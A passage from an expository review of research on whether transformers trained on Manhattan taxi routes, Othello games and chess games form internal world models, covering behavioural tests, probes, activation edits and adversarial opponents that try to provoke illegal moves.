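The ordinary transformer also did much better here than in the original experiment, where the random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and 0.74 on the same detours. The researchers had made six passes through the data instead of one and used a deep, narrow network with 48 layers and only 88 million parameters. They had also tested only pairs of intersections at most 50 moves apart, while Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. They chose the shorter limit because random walks don't teach a model to find short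 routes, so a very distant destination tests long-range planning as well as the map.

That is a fair reason, but the shorter distances probably raised the scores on their own, since Beckmann and colleagues found that compression falls steeply as the destination gets farther away. Together, the new settings added 0.15 to the ordinary transformer's compression score and the new objective added another 0.06, so a score from this benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

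The four results also suggest that compression measures something other than the ability to recover from a wrong turn. The model trained to predict further tokens jointly had half the compression score of the ordinarily trained model but handled detours slightly better. The model trained to predict them separately had the same compression score as the ordinary one, but its failure rate on detours was 5 percent rather than 15.

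### Predicting several turns ahead

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found a drawback to training models to predict several tokens ahead. Suppose the training data contain two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict only the next step learns that A leads to C. If it must also predict E two steps ahead from A, both C and D look like useful next steps, because both lead to E. In a small linear model, this extra training goal strengthened the link from A to D, although the data contained no such street.

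The same effect appeared in transformers trained on an artificial street network with 100 intersections. Predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut from 0.000022 to 0.000133 and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 0.998 to 0.989. These changes are small, but a single illegal move makes a route invalid.

Their remedy keeps the predictions of later tokens but adds two constraints. The model's internal prediction for a later step must match the internal state it reaches after reading the turns in between, and must stay close to the model's code for the token it is predicting. On the artificial network, this reduced the probability of an illegal shortcut to 0.000082, still well above the probability with ordinary training.

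For the taxi benchmark, they used the shortest-path data, a 12-layer model and random detours at only 1 percent of turns. Their ordinary transformer came very close to the original results, scoring 0.108 on compression and 0.692 on detours. Training it to predict eight tokens raised the scores to 0.114 and 0.716, and adding the constraint raised them to 0.143 and 0.733. The improvements over ordinary training are small but probably real, since they are about twice their standard errors.

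These detour scores are not comparable with the 95 percent above, because the training routes and the detour rates both differ. Detours are so rare here that most rides have none, so a model that failed after every detour could still score nearly 0.7. Even with the constraint, the model must have failed on most of the rides that included a detour.

While compression improved, distinction precision fell from 0.357 with ordinary training to 0.285 with the constrained eight-token method, a larger change than the gain in compression. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to a trade-off in predicting several tokens ahead, which makes the internal states of routes that share a future more similar but can also blur real differences between them. The constraint reduced the drop when the model predicted four tokens (distinction precision was 0.327 with it and 0.298 without), but not when it predicted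 eight.

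## What was found inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues drew maps from the random-walk model's routes, but these could not show whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the streets or from errors in tracking the taxi's position. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the model's activations and found a largely accurate map of Manhattan. They traced most of the illegal moves to errors in the model's estimate of the taxi's position.

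### Reading the taxi's position and changing it

For each token, the model keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, which each of its 48 layers reads and adds to. Beckmann and colleagues averaged this list over many moments when the taxi was at a given intersection, then subtracted the overall average. The result is the intersection's code, a direction in 1,600-dimensional space.

To find the taxi in a new ride, the researchers picked the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18 this gave the right answer 99.7 percent of the time, and accuracy was at least 90 percent at 99.6 percent of intersections. A linear function of the averages also predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections almost exactly (R² = 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network).

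To test whether the model uses this position, the researchers tried an edit they call teleportation. Suppose corners X and T are each one move from the destination, but a taxi at X must go north and a taxi at T must go east. The taxi reaches X one move after leaving its origin. At layer 11, the researchers subtract X's code from the activations and add T's. If the model uses the code to determine the next move, it should now output east.

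They did this in 24,877 situations covering 4,202 intersections. The average probability of the move that would be correct from T rose from 10 to 57 percent. For 94 percent of the intersections, the model chose that move in more than half of the situations. The paper's more prominent figure, 99.3 percent, counts an intersection if the edit worked even once. In a sample of 200 situations, the edit succeeded 93 percent of the time. It succeeded 8 percent of the time with the codes of random intersections.

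### Do the codes connect into streets?

A map also needs streets, so Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether each intersection's code contains its legal exits. They passed the intersection's average activations at layer 31 directly to the model's output stage and counted a direction as legal if its probability exceeded 1 percent. This gave exactly the right set of exits for 99.4 percent of intersections.

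They then tested in two ways whether the model represents where each exit leads. In the steering test, they added an intersection's code to a short prompt and replaced the prompt's other activations with averages, so that no real route could supply clues. They fed in a move, such as "north", and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3 percent.

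The probing test used eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, trained to predict the next intersection's code from the model's activations during ordinary rides. On intersections left out of their training, the probes found the correct neighbor for 89.2 percent of queries, compared with 0.03 percent for probes trained on shuffled answers.

Both scores are well below the 99 percent for intersections, but the model may not be missing a tenth or a quarter of the streets, because the steering test supplies only one past position and the model normally uses many. Two smaller models from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* navigate better than the large one but do much worse on this test, ranking the right intersection in the top five for only 40 and 17.5 percent of streets. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a high steering score as evidence that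 a model encodes streets and a low one as uninformative. This rule is reasonable, but they adopted it after seeing these results, and under it the evidence that the smaller models encode streets comes mostly from probes.

A probe could often find the right neighboring intersection even if the model doesn't represent the street leading there. The codes contain each intersection's location, so a probe for "north" could learn to shift that location by about a block and choose the nearest match.

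### A running position and a compass

A network could locate the taxi by adding up every move since the origin, or by updating an earlier estimate. To test which method this model uses, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the activations of earlier tokens, then read the taxi's current position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Accuracy was 60 percent when they kept only the most recent earlier position, 92 percent when they kept the last six, and 99 percent when they kept the last twenty. Erasing the record of earlier moves instead had almost no effect. The model keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position, which it updates from a window of recent positions.

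This may be better evidence that the model represents streets than either street test. Even on the difficult routes used to draw the maps, the strongest code was for a wrong intersection at only 1.5 percent of steps. To update its estimate that reliably, the model must have some way of computing where a street leads, at least for the streets it drives along.

Beckmann and colleagues also found a two-dimensional plane in the activations, which they call the goal compass, where the angle corresponds to the direction of the destination with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the angle to a chosen bearing at each move, the taxi went that way, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the plane, more than 99 percent of moves were still legal, but the share of taxis that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. Removing a random plane made no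 difference. The model thus has separate mechanisms for making legal moves and for heading toward the destination.

Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The model learned from random walks, and its completed routes between points 10 to 25 moves apart averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. Editing the activations along this direction reduced the average to 1.26 times, while the share of rides ending at the destination fell only from 95 to 89 percent. So the model can produce nearly direct routes, although such routes must be rare among random walks of this length.

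### How an accurate map produces bad routes

The model has codes for 4,516 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so the codes cannot all be perpendicular. Ninety percent of the variation among them lies in 244 dimensions, so they overlap more than they have to. Researchers call this kind of overlap superposition. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbor is 48 degrees, so whenever one code is active, others are partly active too.

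Intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar codes. Beckmann and colleagues divided the intersections into 104 groups by their exits and found that 91 percent of the codes were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this clustering affordance packing, and it makes many mistakes harmless. If the model confuses two corners that both permit only north and east, its next move will still be legal, and the earlier positions can help it recover.

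More serious errors occur when the signal for the true position is weak compared with the noise, meaning activity along the codes of other intersections. Noise increases with the number of moves. The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, the route is unusual, or the intersection's code overlaps with many others. The signal drops sharply once the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. This is true of 0.1 percent of the moments in rides like the training data. It is true of 5.4 percent of the moments on routes like those used for the map drawings, where these moments produced 57 percent of the rides that went off the streets.

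Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Beckmann and colleagues chose moments late in a ride when the model had the right position. When they weakened the signal and added noise, the model began to make illegal moves. In the second, they added the code of a particular wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48 percent of cases, and all of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random edits had this effect in at most 12 percent of cases.

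They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what was happening in the activations just before. For each type, they also cleared the noise and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared:

| Type of failure | What happens | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong code that partly overlaps with the true one becomes strongest | 25% | 80% |
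| Silent slip | The true code is still strongest, but wrong codes favor illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| Full corruption | A wrong code with little resemblance to the true one becomes strongest | 29% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to stop appears late in the ride, along with strong noise | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining 6.5 percent, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below one in a thousand, but random sampling picked one anyway.

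These errors explain much of the tangled map, since the drawing algorithm could represent them only as false streets. But in the rerun by Beckmann and colleagues, 19 percent of rides missed their destination, while only 8.5 percent included an illegal move. Many of the failed rides without an illegal move probably ran out of moves, because the model takes wandering routes like those it was trained on and can make only 99 moves.

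### Detours and compression reconsidered

The forced turns in the adversarial detour test almost always led away from the destination, so the taxi spent much of the ride in the conditions that weaken the position signal. In 32 percent of moments, it had made at least 40 moves and had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4 percent in rides like the training data. All four types of failure occurred again, and full corruption accounted for nearly half of the illegal moves.

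Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In all 146 pairs, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection.

The mistakes came later, and about 28 percent of the continuations included an illegal move, with the same four types of failure. A pair of routes fails if the model makes an illegal move after one but correctly rejects that move after the other. This fits the score's fall from 0.983 to 0.167 as the researchers moved the destination farther away.

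Finding the same intersection after both routes doesn't prove that the activations were the same. The model also uses recent positions, which differ between the two routes, and small differences could matter later. Such differences probably weren't the main cause of the failures, though, because the strength of the position signal differed between routes about as much in the pairs that passed as in those that failed.

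A model can also get a high compression score without having learned the streets. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model for 300,000 updates and tested it during training. After 200 updates it scored 0.40 on compression, although fewer than 2 percent of its rides stayed on real streets. A model can score well this way by giving the same wrong continuations for both routes in a pair, as the blind model does in the dropping game. By 1,500 updates the score had fallen to zero, and it ended at 0.48.

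### How much does the correct position repair?

If the model fails because it loses track of the taxi, giving it the correct position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's code at layer 11 after every move, which requires knowing the real map:

| Test | Original model | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
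| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit eliminated about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, which is good evidence that poor localization causes most illegal moves. It eliminated only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the shortfall in compression. Some detour failures have other causes, such as the model stopping at the wrong place, which happened in about 11 percent of the rides. The edit also used only one layer and one fixed strength, so it may not have fully restored the position.

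The smaller models raise a further doubt about compression. The one trained to predict its own next state put the taxi at the wrong intersection about a sixth as often as the large model did, and 97.3 percent of its rides had no illegal moves, the same as for the large model after the repair. Yet it scored 0.556 on compression, compared with 0.691 for the repaired model. If compression mainly measured localization errors, the smaller model should have scored much higher. Something else must also lower the score, perhaps legal moves with probabilities close to the acceptance threshold.

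### Was the behavioral verdict wrong?

The random-walk model makes illegal moves, so it fails the definition of recovery regardless of what its activations contain. But Vafa and colleagues also described its "underlying world model" as incoherent, and others made more explicit claims about its internal workings. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that a model could give nearly perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

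Quanta Magazine drew a similar conclusion in 2025 and cited the collapse in performance when 1 percent of the streets were blocked, but only the models trained on shortest paths collapsed. The random-walk model did fail under heavier detours, but the explanation that it had no accurate internal map now looks wrong.

However, the taxi model's failures come partly from how it stores its map, not only from poor localization. The same intersection codes make up the map and carry the current position, and their overlap is one reason the position gets lost. Beckmann and colleagues also computed each code by averaging over many moments in time, which removes noise that the model has to deal with on every ride.

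Whether such a map counts as a coherent world model depends partly on the definition. Li and colleagues describe heated conversations about world models in which the point of disagreement was unclear. The model has a world model if that means a structure that matches the environment and guides the output, at least in the conditions it was trained for. Late in a long ride, it still uses the map but often tracks its position incorrectly. If "coherent" means that its answers fit together in all legal situations, it doesn't qualify. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to assess separately how well a model represents streets, tracks its position and chooses a direction. That seems more useful, because each can fail without the others.

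Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. In July 2025, more than a year before this study, Vafa wrote that behavior on new tasks better captures what we want from foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. By that standard, the detour failures still count against the taxi model, regardless of their cause.

### Models trained on shortest paths

The good news about the random-walk model doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five models, choosing the best layer for each:

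| Model | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection found by probe | Exits exactly right | Compass steering error | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° | 0.054 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° | 0.524 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° | 0.523 |
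| Random walks, small, own next state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° | 0.556 |

The shortest-path models have a working representation of direction but only a weak map. This is consistent with their efficient routes and their failure after a wrong turn. So the behavioral tests correctly identified which training routes produce better maps, although they misrepresented the map in the best of the three original models.

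The shortest-path models may contain position information despite their low scores. In the model trained on exact shortest paths, a linear probe found the intersection 92 percent of the time, and the averaging method found it 54 percent of the time. But teleportation worked in only about 20 percent of cases with the probe's directions and about 35 percent with the averaged codes. These models seem to represent position in a different form, or to use it less.

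Under the original settings, the two small models lose most of their apparent advantage in compression over the large one. But they handle detours better, completing about 78 percent of adversarial rides, perhaps partly because they were trained longer.

Experiments on much smaller maps also suggest that random walks favor map-like representations. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained transformers on four-by-four grids whose nodes had new random names in every sequence, so a model had to infer each layout from the sequence. One model learned to continue random walks, while others learned to give the shortest path between two nodes after processing a walk through the grid.

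In the random-walk model, the researchers could read each node's coordinates from the activations by layer 8. The model still completed loops perfectly when they erased the activations for all earlier directions from that layer on. The shortest-path models relied on those directions through all 12 layers, even after one of them was trained further on random-walk inputs. The last layers of the random-walk model also grouped nodes by their legal moves, much as the taxi model does.

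The random-walk model generalized to five-by-five grids, where it predicted 98.3 percent of next steps correctly. A shortest-path model that was perfect on its own task found only 3.6 percent of the paths between opposite edges of a five-by-five grid. These scores come from different tasks and the models had different training objectives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the routes.

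## Othello models

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two transformers trained on games of Othello. Other researchers had already examined these models' internals, and Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes their results as perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in language models. The behavioral test results were consistent with that evidence for one of the models, but the other scored very low.

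### The game and the training data

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves. A list of moves gives the square of each new disc but not the discs that changed color, so finding the legal next moves requires working out how all the earlier moves changed the board.

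In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move from such lists. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The networks received no information about the rules, the colors or which squares are neighbors. One model learned from about 112,000 championship games, and the other from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

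On new games of the same kind, the synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the championship model's 5.17 percent, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another model on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen games was 0.02 percent, so it can't have relied on memorized games. Its training games may have included some of the same positions, though, because different openings can lead to the same board.

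### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had error rates at the best layers of 1.7 percent for the synthetic model and 9.4 percent for the championship model, compared with about 25 percent for an untrained network.

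Mitchell was not impressed by this result because a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a compressed copy of the move list. The probe's poor results on the untrained network weaken her objection, but they could also arise because an untrained network keeps a worse record of the moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white as earlier linear probes had. A linear probe using the new labels recovered the synthetic model's board with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the best linear probe using black and white.

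The probe's labels matter because the players alternate. If the network has a direction in its activations for "belongs to the player about to move", that direction corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but its weights are fixed. Some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

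The discs' colors are the important part of this result because a linear function of the move list generally can't determine them. It can determine which squares are empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Mitchell writes that the new result made her rethink her position, and that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues gradually changed the activations until the probe decoded a different color for one disc, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

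The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that at least 94 percent of the edited cases had no errors. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games.

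Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the synthetic model predicts moves from an internal board. They did not study the championship model.

### Automaton scores and detours

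Vafa and colleagues tested both models for compression, which requires that two openings leading to the same board permit the same continuations, and for distinction between different boards. The table adds the earlier results for comparison:

| Training games | Illegal top predictions | Nonlinear probe errors | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
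| None (untrained) | 93.29% | 25.4% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 5.17% | 9.4% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's compression score is impressive because a single disagreement fails a pair. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that at least two of them had reached. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves, so the 30 continuations for each pair probably ran for about 50 moves each. If disagreements were independent, a score of 0.98 would allow only about one disagreement per 75,000 moves.

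For the same reason, a score of 0.00 reveals little about how badly a model fails. A model that made inconsistent predictions on one move in 200 would almost never pass. The championship model gets the same compression score as an untrained network, although its distinction precision and its legal predictions show that it has learned a lot about the game.

Vafa and colleagues also repeated the detour test from the taxi experiments, with the same two types of detour. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal to the end:

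| Training games | Detour type | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | Random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Championship | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic | Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The championship model's perfect score in games without detours is surprising. With an error rate of 5.17 percent per move, and errors spread evenly, only about 4 percent of 60-move games would be free of illegal moves. The model probably does better in its own games because it picks the moves to which it assigns the highest probability, and so stays in positions similar to those in its training data.

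Vafa and colleagues write that with detours the championship model "fails immediately". That is too strong for random detours at 10 percent of turns. If about one in 20 of the model's own moves were illegal, which is close to its error rate on championship games, a 60-move game would stay legal about 5 percent of the time. The model still usually makes legal moves in these positions, but not reliably enough to finish most games without an illegal move.

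### Why the earlier tests made the models look alike

The championship model made about 500 times as many illegal predictions as the synthetic model, although Vafa and colleagues say that the existing tests showed the two performing similarly. The gap looks small only when we express the scores as 94.8 and 99.99 percent legal. The probe scores also make the gap look small because they are averages over single squares. The championship model's error rate of 9.4 percent means that it gets about six of the board's 64 squares wrong, enough to misjudge several moves, while the synthetic model gets about one wrong.

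Li and colleagues had tested the championship model on other championship games, where it could do well by relying on common sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues took their boards from random games, which are just like the synthetic model's training data but quickly reach positions that strong players would avoid. The comparison therefore measures both how the championship model handles unfamiliar positions and what it has learned about the rules.

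The acceptance threshold of 0.01 also favors the synthetic model. When players choose at random among the legal moves, a perfect predictor gives each move the same probability. At most 60 squares are empty, so this probability is at least 1/60, or about 0.017, and no legal move falls below the threshold.

The championship model probably gives low probabilities to legal but bad moves, the same problem that Balogh and Jelasity described for models of strong chess players. A move next to an empty corner, for example, often lets the opponent take the corner, so experts rarely play it. A probability of 0.005 may then be right, but the test counts the move as rejected. The edits by Li and colleagues support this interpretation. They changed the internal representation of one square at a time and measured the effect on the model's top move. In the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were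 almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it predicts good moves.

As with shortest routes, this lowers distinction recall more than it lowers compression. The tester finds differences between two boards by playing random legal continuations, many of which include moves that experts avoid. The recall of 0.27 is therefore weak evidence that the championship model confuses different boards.

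The opening moves contain evidence about the players' skill, which may lower the compression score somewhat too, because even a good predictor might expect different moves on the same board after different openings. Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold for the taxi models but not for Othello, so we don't know how much of the failure comes from probabilities close to 0.01.

The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the model's top choice is legal. Its results are the best evidence that the championship model's legal play depends on familiar positions.

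Vafa and colleagues conclude that, as with taxi routes, models trained on random data recover more structure than those trained on real-world data. But their random-data model was trained on about 180 times as many games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) suggests that the number of games matters a great deal. GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 13.6 percent of the time after training on 200,000 random games, 10.4 percent after 2 million, and less than 0.1 percent after the full set of more than 20 million. After training on the full championship set, it did so 5.6 percent of the time. Each model was tested on its own kind of game, so the random and championship figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a small number of random games doesn't produce accurate play. A fairer test would score a model trained on about 112,000 random games, to match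 the number of games used for the real-world model.

### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven language models of different designs and sizes, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the ability to learn legal Othello moves doesn't depend on one particular transformer. Models first trained on ordinary text often did worse.

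When the models had to produce two moves at a time, error rates rose to between 3 and 6 percent for the synthetic set and between 22 and 37 percent for the championship set. The rise on synthetic games is hard to interpret, because a legal first move leads to another ordinary position, where a model that is nearly always right about the next move should be right again. The two-move test probably measures something besides knowledge of the board.

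Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for world models comes from comparing the models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, and the similarity after mapping ranged from 69 to 97 percent. This evidence seems weaker than the earlier probes, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The models had all been given the same moves, so their activations could match without representing the board. The comparison also included models trained on only 20,000 games. Of these, the ones trained on synthetic games made illegal predictions 24 to 38 percent of the time, so they can hardly share an accurate representation of the board.

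### A bag of local rules

The edits showed that the synthetic model uses an internal board, but not how it computes that board or finds the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that the model does this with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is wrong if, for example, B4 holds the other player's disc and the move to A4 does not trap it. Later layers usually correct such mistakes.

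The network finds legal moves in a similar way. Each of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal consists of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Lin and colleagues call their report interim and say they can't rule out that the network uses a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

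Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules about the board. In layer 5, a short decision tree based on the board predicted most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. For each square, they then switched off the neurons that respond to one of the board patterns that make a move there legal. The move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 29 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 9 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons therefore affect the model's output, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most positions with the pattern, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

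One such mechanism may be a shortcut for the endgame. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model sometimes identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer, before its representation of the full board is correct. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so rough rules may be enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in this half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

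This is consistent with near-perfect behavior, because a large enough set of local rules can give the right answer on almost every board. Some readers of the 2024 report argued that any solution would look like this inside the network. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs many local checks, and if it ran them all at once, they could look like unrelated rules. Replaying a game exactly can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. These are good reasons not to expect a neat step-by-step procedure. Still, an exact program wouldn't contain rules that are sometimes wrong and need correcting, so the network's method seems to be partly approximate.

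If so, we should expect errors where the approximations work least well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the synthetic model gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 percent at move 58. Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board becomes less accurate near the end. The automaton scores could easily miss these errors, because an illegal move that the model accepts after both histories lowers neither compression nor distinction precision. Vafa and colleagues say that the synthetic model recovers the true world model, but it probably doesn't quite meet their own definition of doing so.

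Mitchell takes the local rules to mean that the model lacks an abstract understanding of Othello, since rules about particular squares wouldn't carry over to a ten-by-ten board. They probably wouldn't, but nobody can test this directly on this network because it has no tokens for the extra squares. On the ordinary board, any legal sequence of moves, including the adversarial detours, could have appeared in its random training games. We would therefore expect the model to succeed on the detours whether it had learned a compact set of rules or a very large collection of local ones.

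## Chess models under adversarial play

The synthetic Othello model handled adversarial detours almost perfectly, but the moves a model ranks lowest aren't always the most likely to lead it into a mistake. In a February 2026 study, Balogh and Jelasity tested chess models against opponents that search directly for moves that cause mistakes. The strongest opponent made most of the models break the rules in nearly every game, including some models whose moves were more than 99.8 percent legal in ordinary games.

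### Earlier tests of chess models

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and tested its knowledge of the board without a probe. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. They then gave the model part of a game and the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the piece on that square could legally move to the square the model predicted.

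The model's top predicted destination was legal 97.7 percent of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9 percent of the time for other movable pieces. When the researchers took as many top predictions as there were legal destinations, only about 85 percent were legal. They had expected this lower rate because real games contain sensible moves rather than every legal one.

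Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 41 to 92 percent.

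The edited model sometimes played as if the piece's square were empty, rather than just no longer moving the piece. Only 85.4 percent of its moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only if the piece was gone.

Karvonen also found that the activations contain an estimate of the players' skill. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 70 to 17 percent. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, so the model was probably predicting the moves of weak players. Adding a direction for high skill to the activations raised the win rate to 43 percent. Bad play after a strange opening therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the board.

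### What soundness requires

A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation. Unlike recovery, soundness doesn't require the model to allow every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity chose soundness over recovery because, as Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024, a learner can learn to generate only valid sequences under reasonable assumptions.

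The test considers only the move the model chooses, so it needs no probability threshold and doesn't penalize models of skilled players for ignoring bad moves. A single illegal move is enough to disprove soundness.

Passing such a test would prove less than failing it, because a model can be sound without tracking the whole state of the game. In the dropping game, for example, the model that always fills column 1 first is sound even though it doesn't count the disks in column 2. Chess probably has no equally simple rule for finding a legal move, so a sound chess model would need to track much of the board.

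### Five opponents

In each test game, the model plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. It succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or ends the game when the rules don't. The five opponents choose their moves as follows:

- The illegal-reply opponent looks for the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
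- The board-error opponent plays the move that causes the largest error in a linear probe, which reads the board from the model's last layer.
- The unlikely-move opponent plays the move that the model ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours.
- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The cooperative opponent plays the legal move that the model itself ranks highest.

If s is the game so far, the illegal-reply opponent gives each legal move a the score

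f(s, a) = max M(b | s, a),

where M(b | s, a) is the probability the model gives to reply b, and the maximum is over all illegal replies. Suppose the most probable illegal reply has probability 0.02 after one move and 0.30 after another. The opponent plays the second move. The model may still answer legally, but the opponent repeats the search on every turn.

Only the board-error opponent needs the model's activations, so the other four are behavioral tests. Each opponent except the random one would always play the same game against a given model, so the researchers started from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from the training games. Each player's turn counts as one move.

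### Legal in ordinary games, but not sound

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess.

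One of the four training objectives was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the model on all legal moves at once, with equal probability for every square that held a movable piece and then for every square that piece could reach. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a linear board probe trained jointly with the model.

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets (10 million random games, Stockfish and Lichess) made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against the next-token models trained on random games:

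| Random training games | Legal moves in test games | Cooperative | Random | Unlikely move | Board error | Illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 41.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
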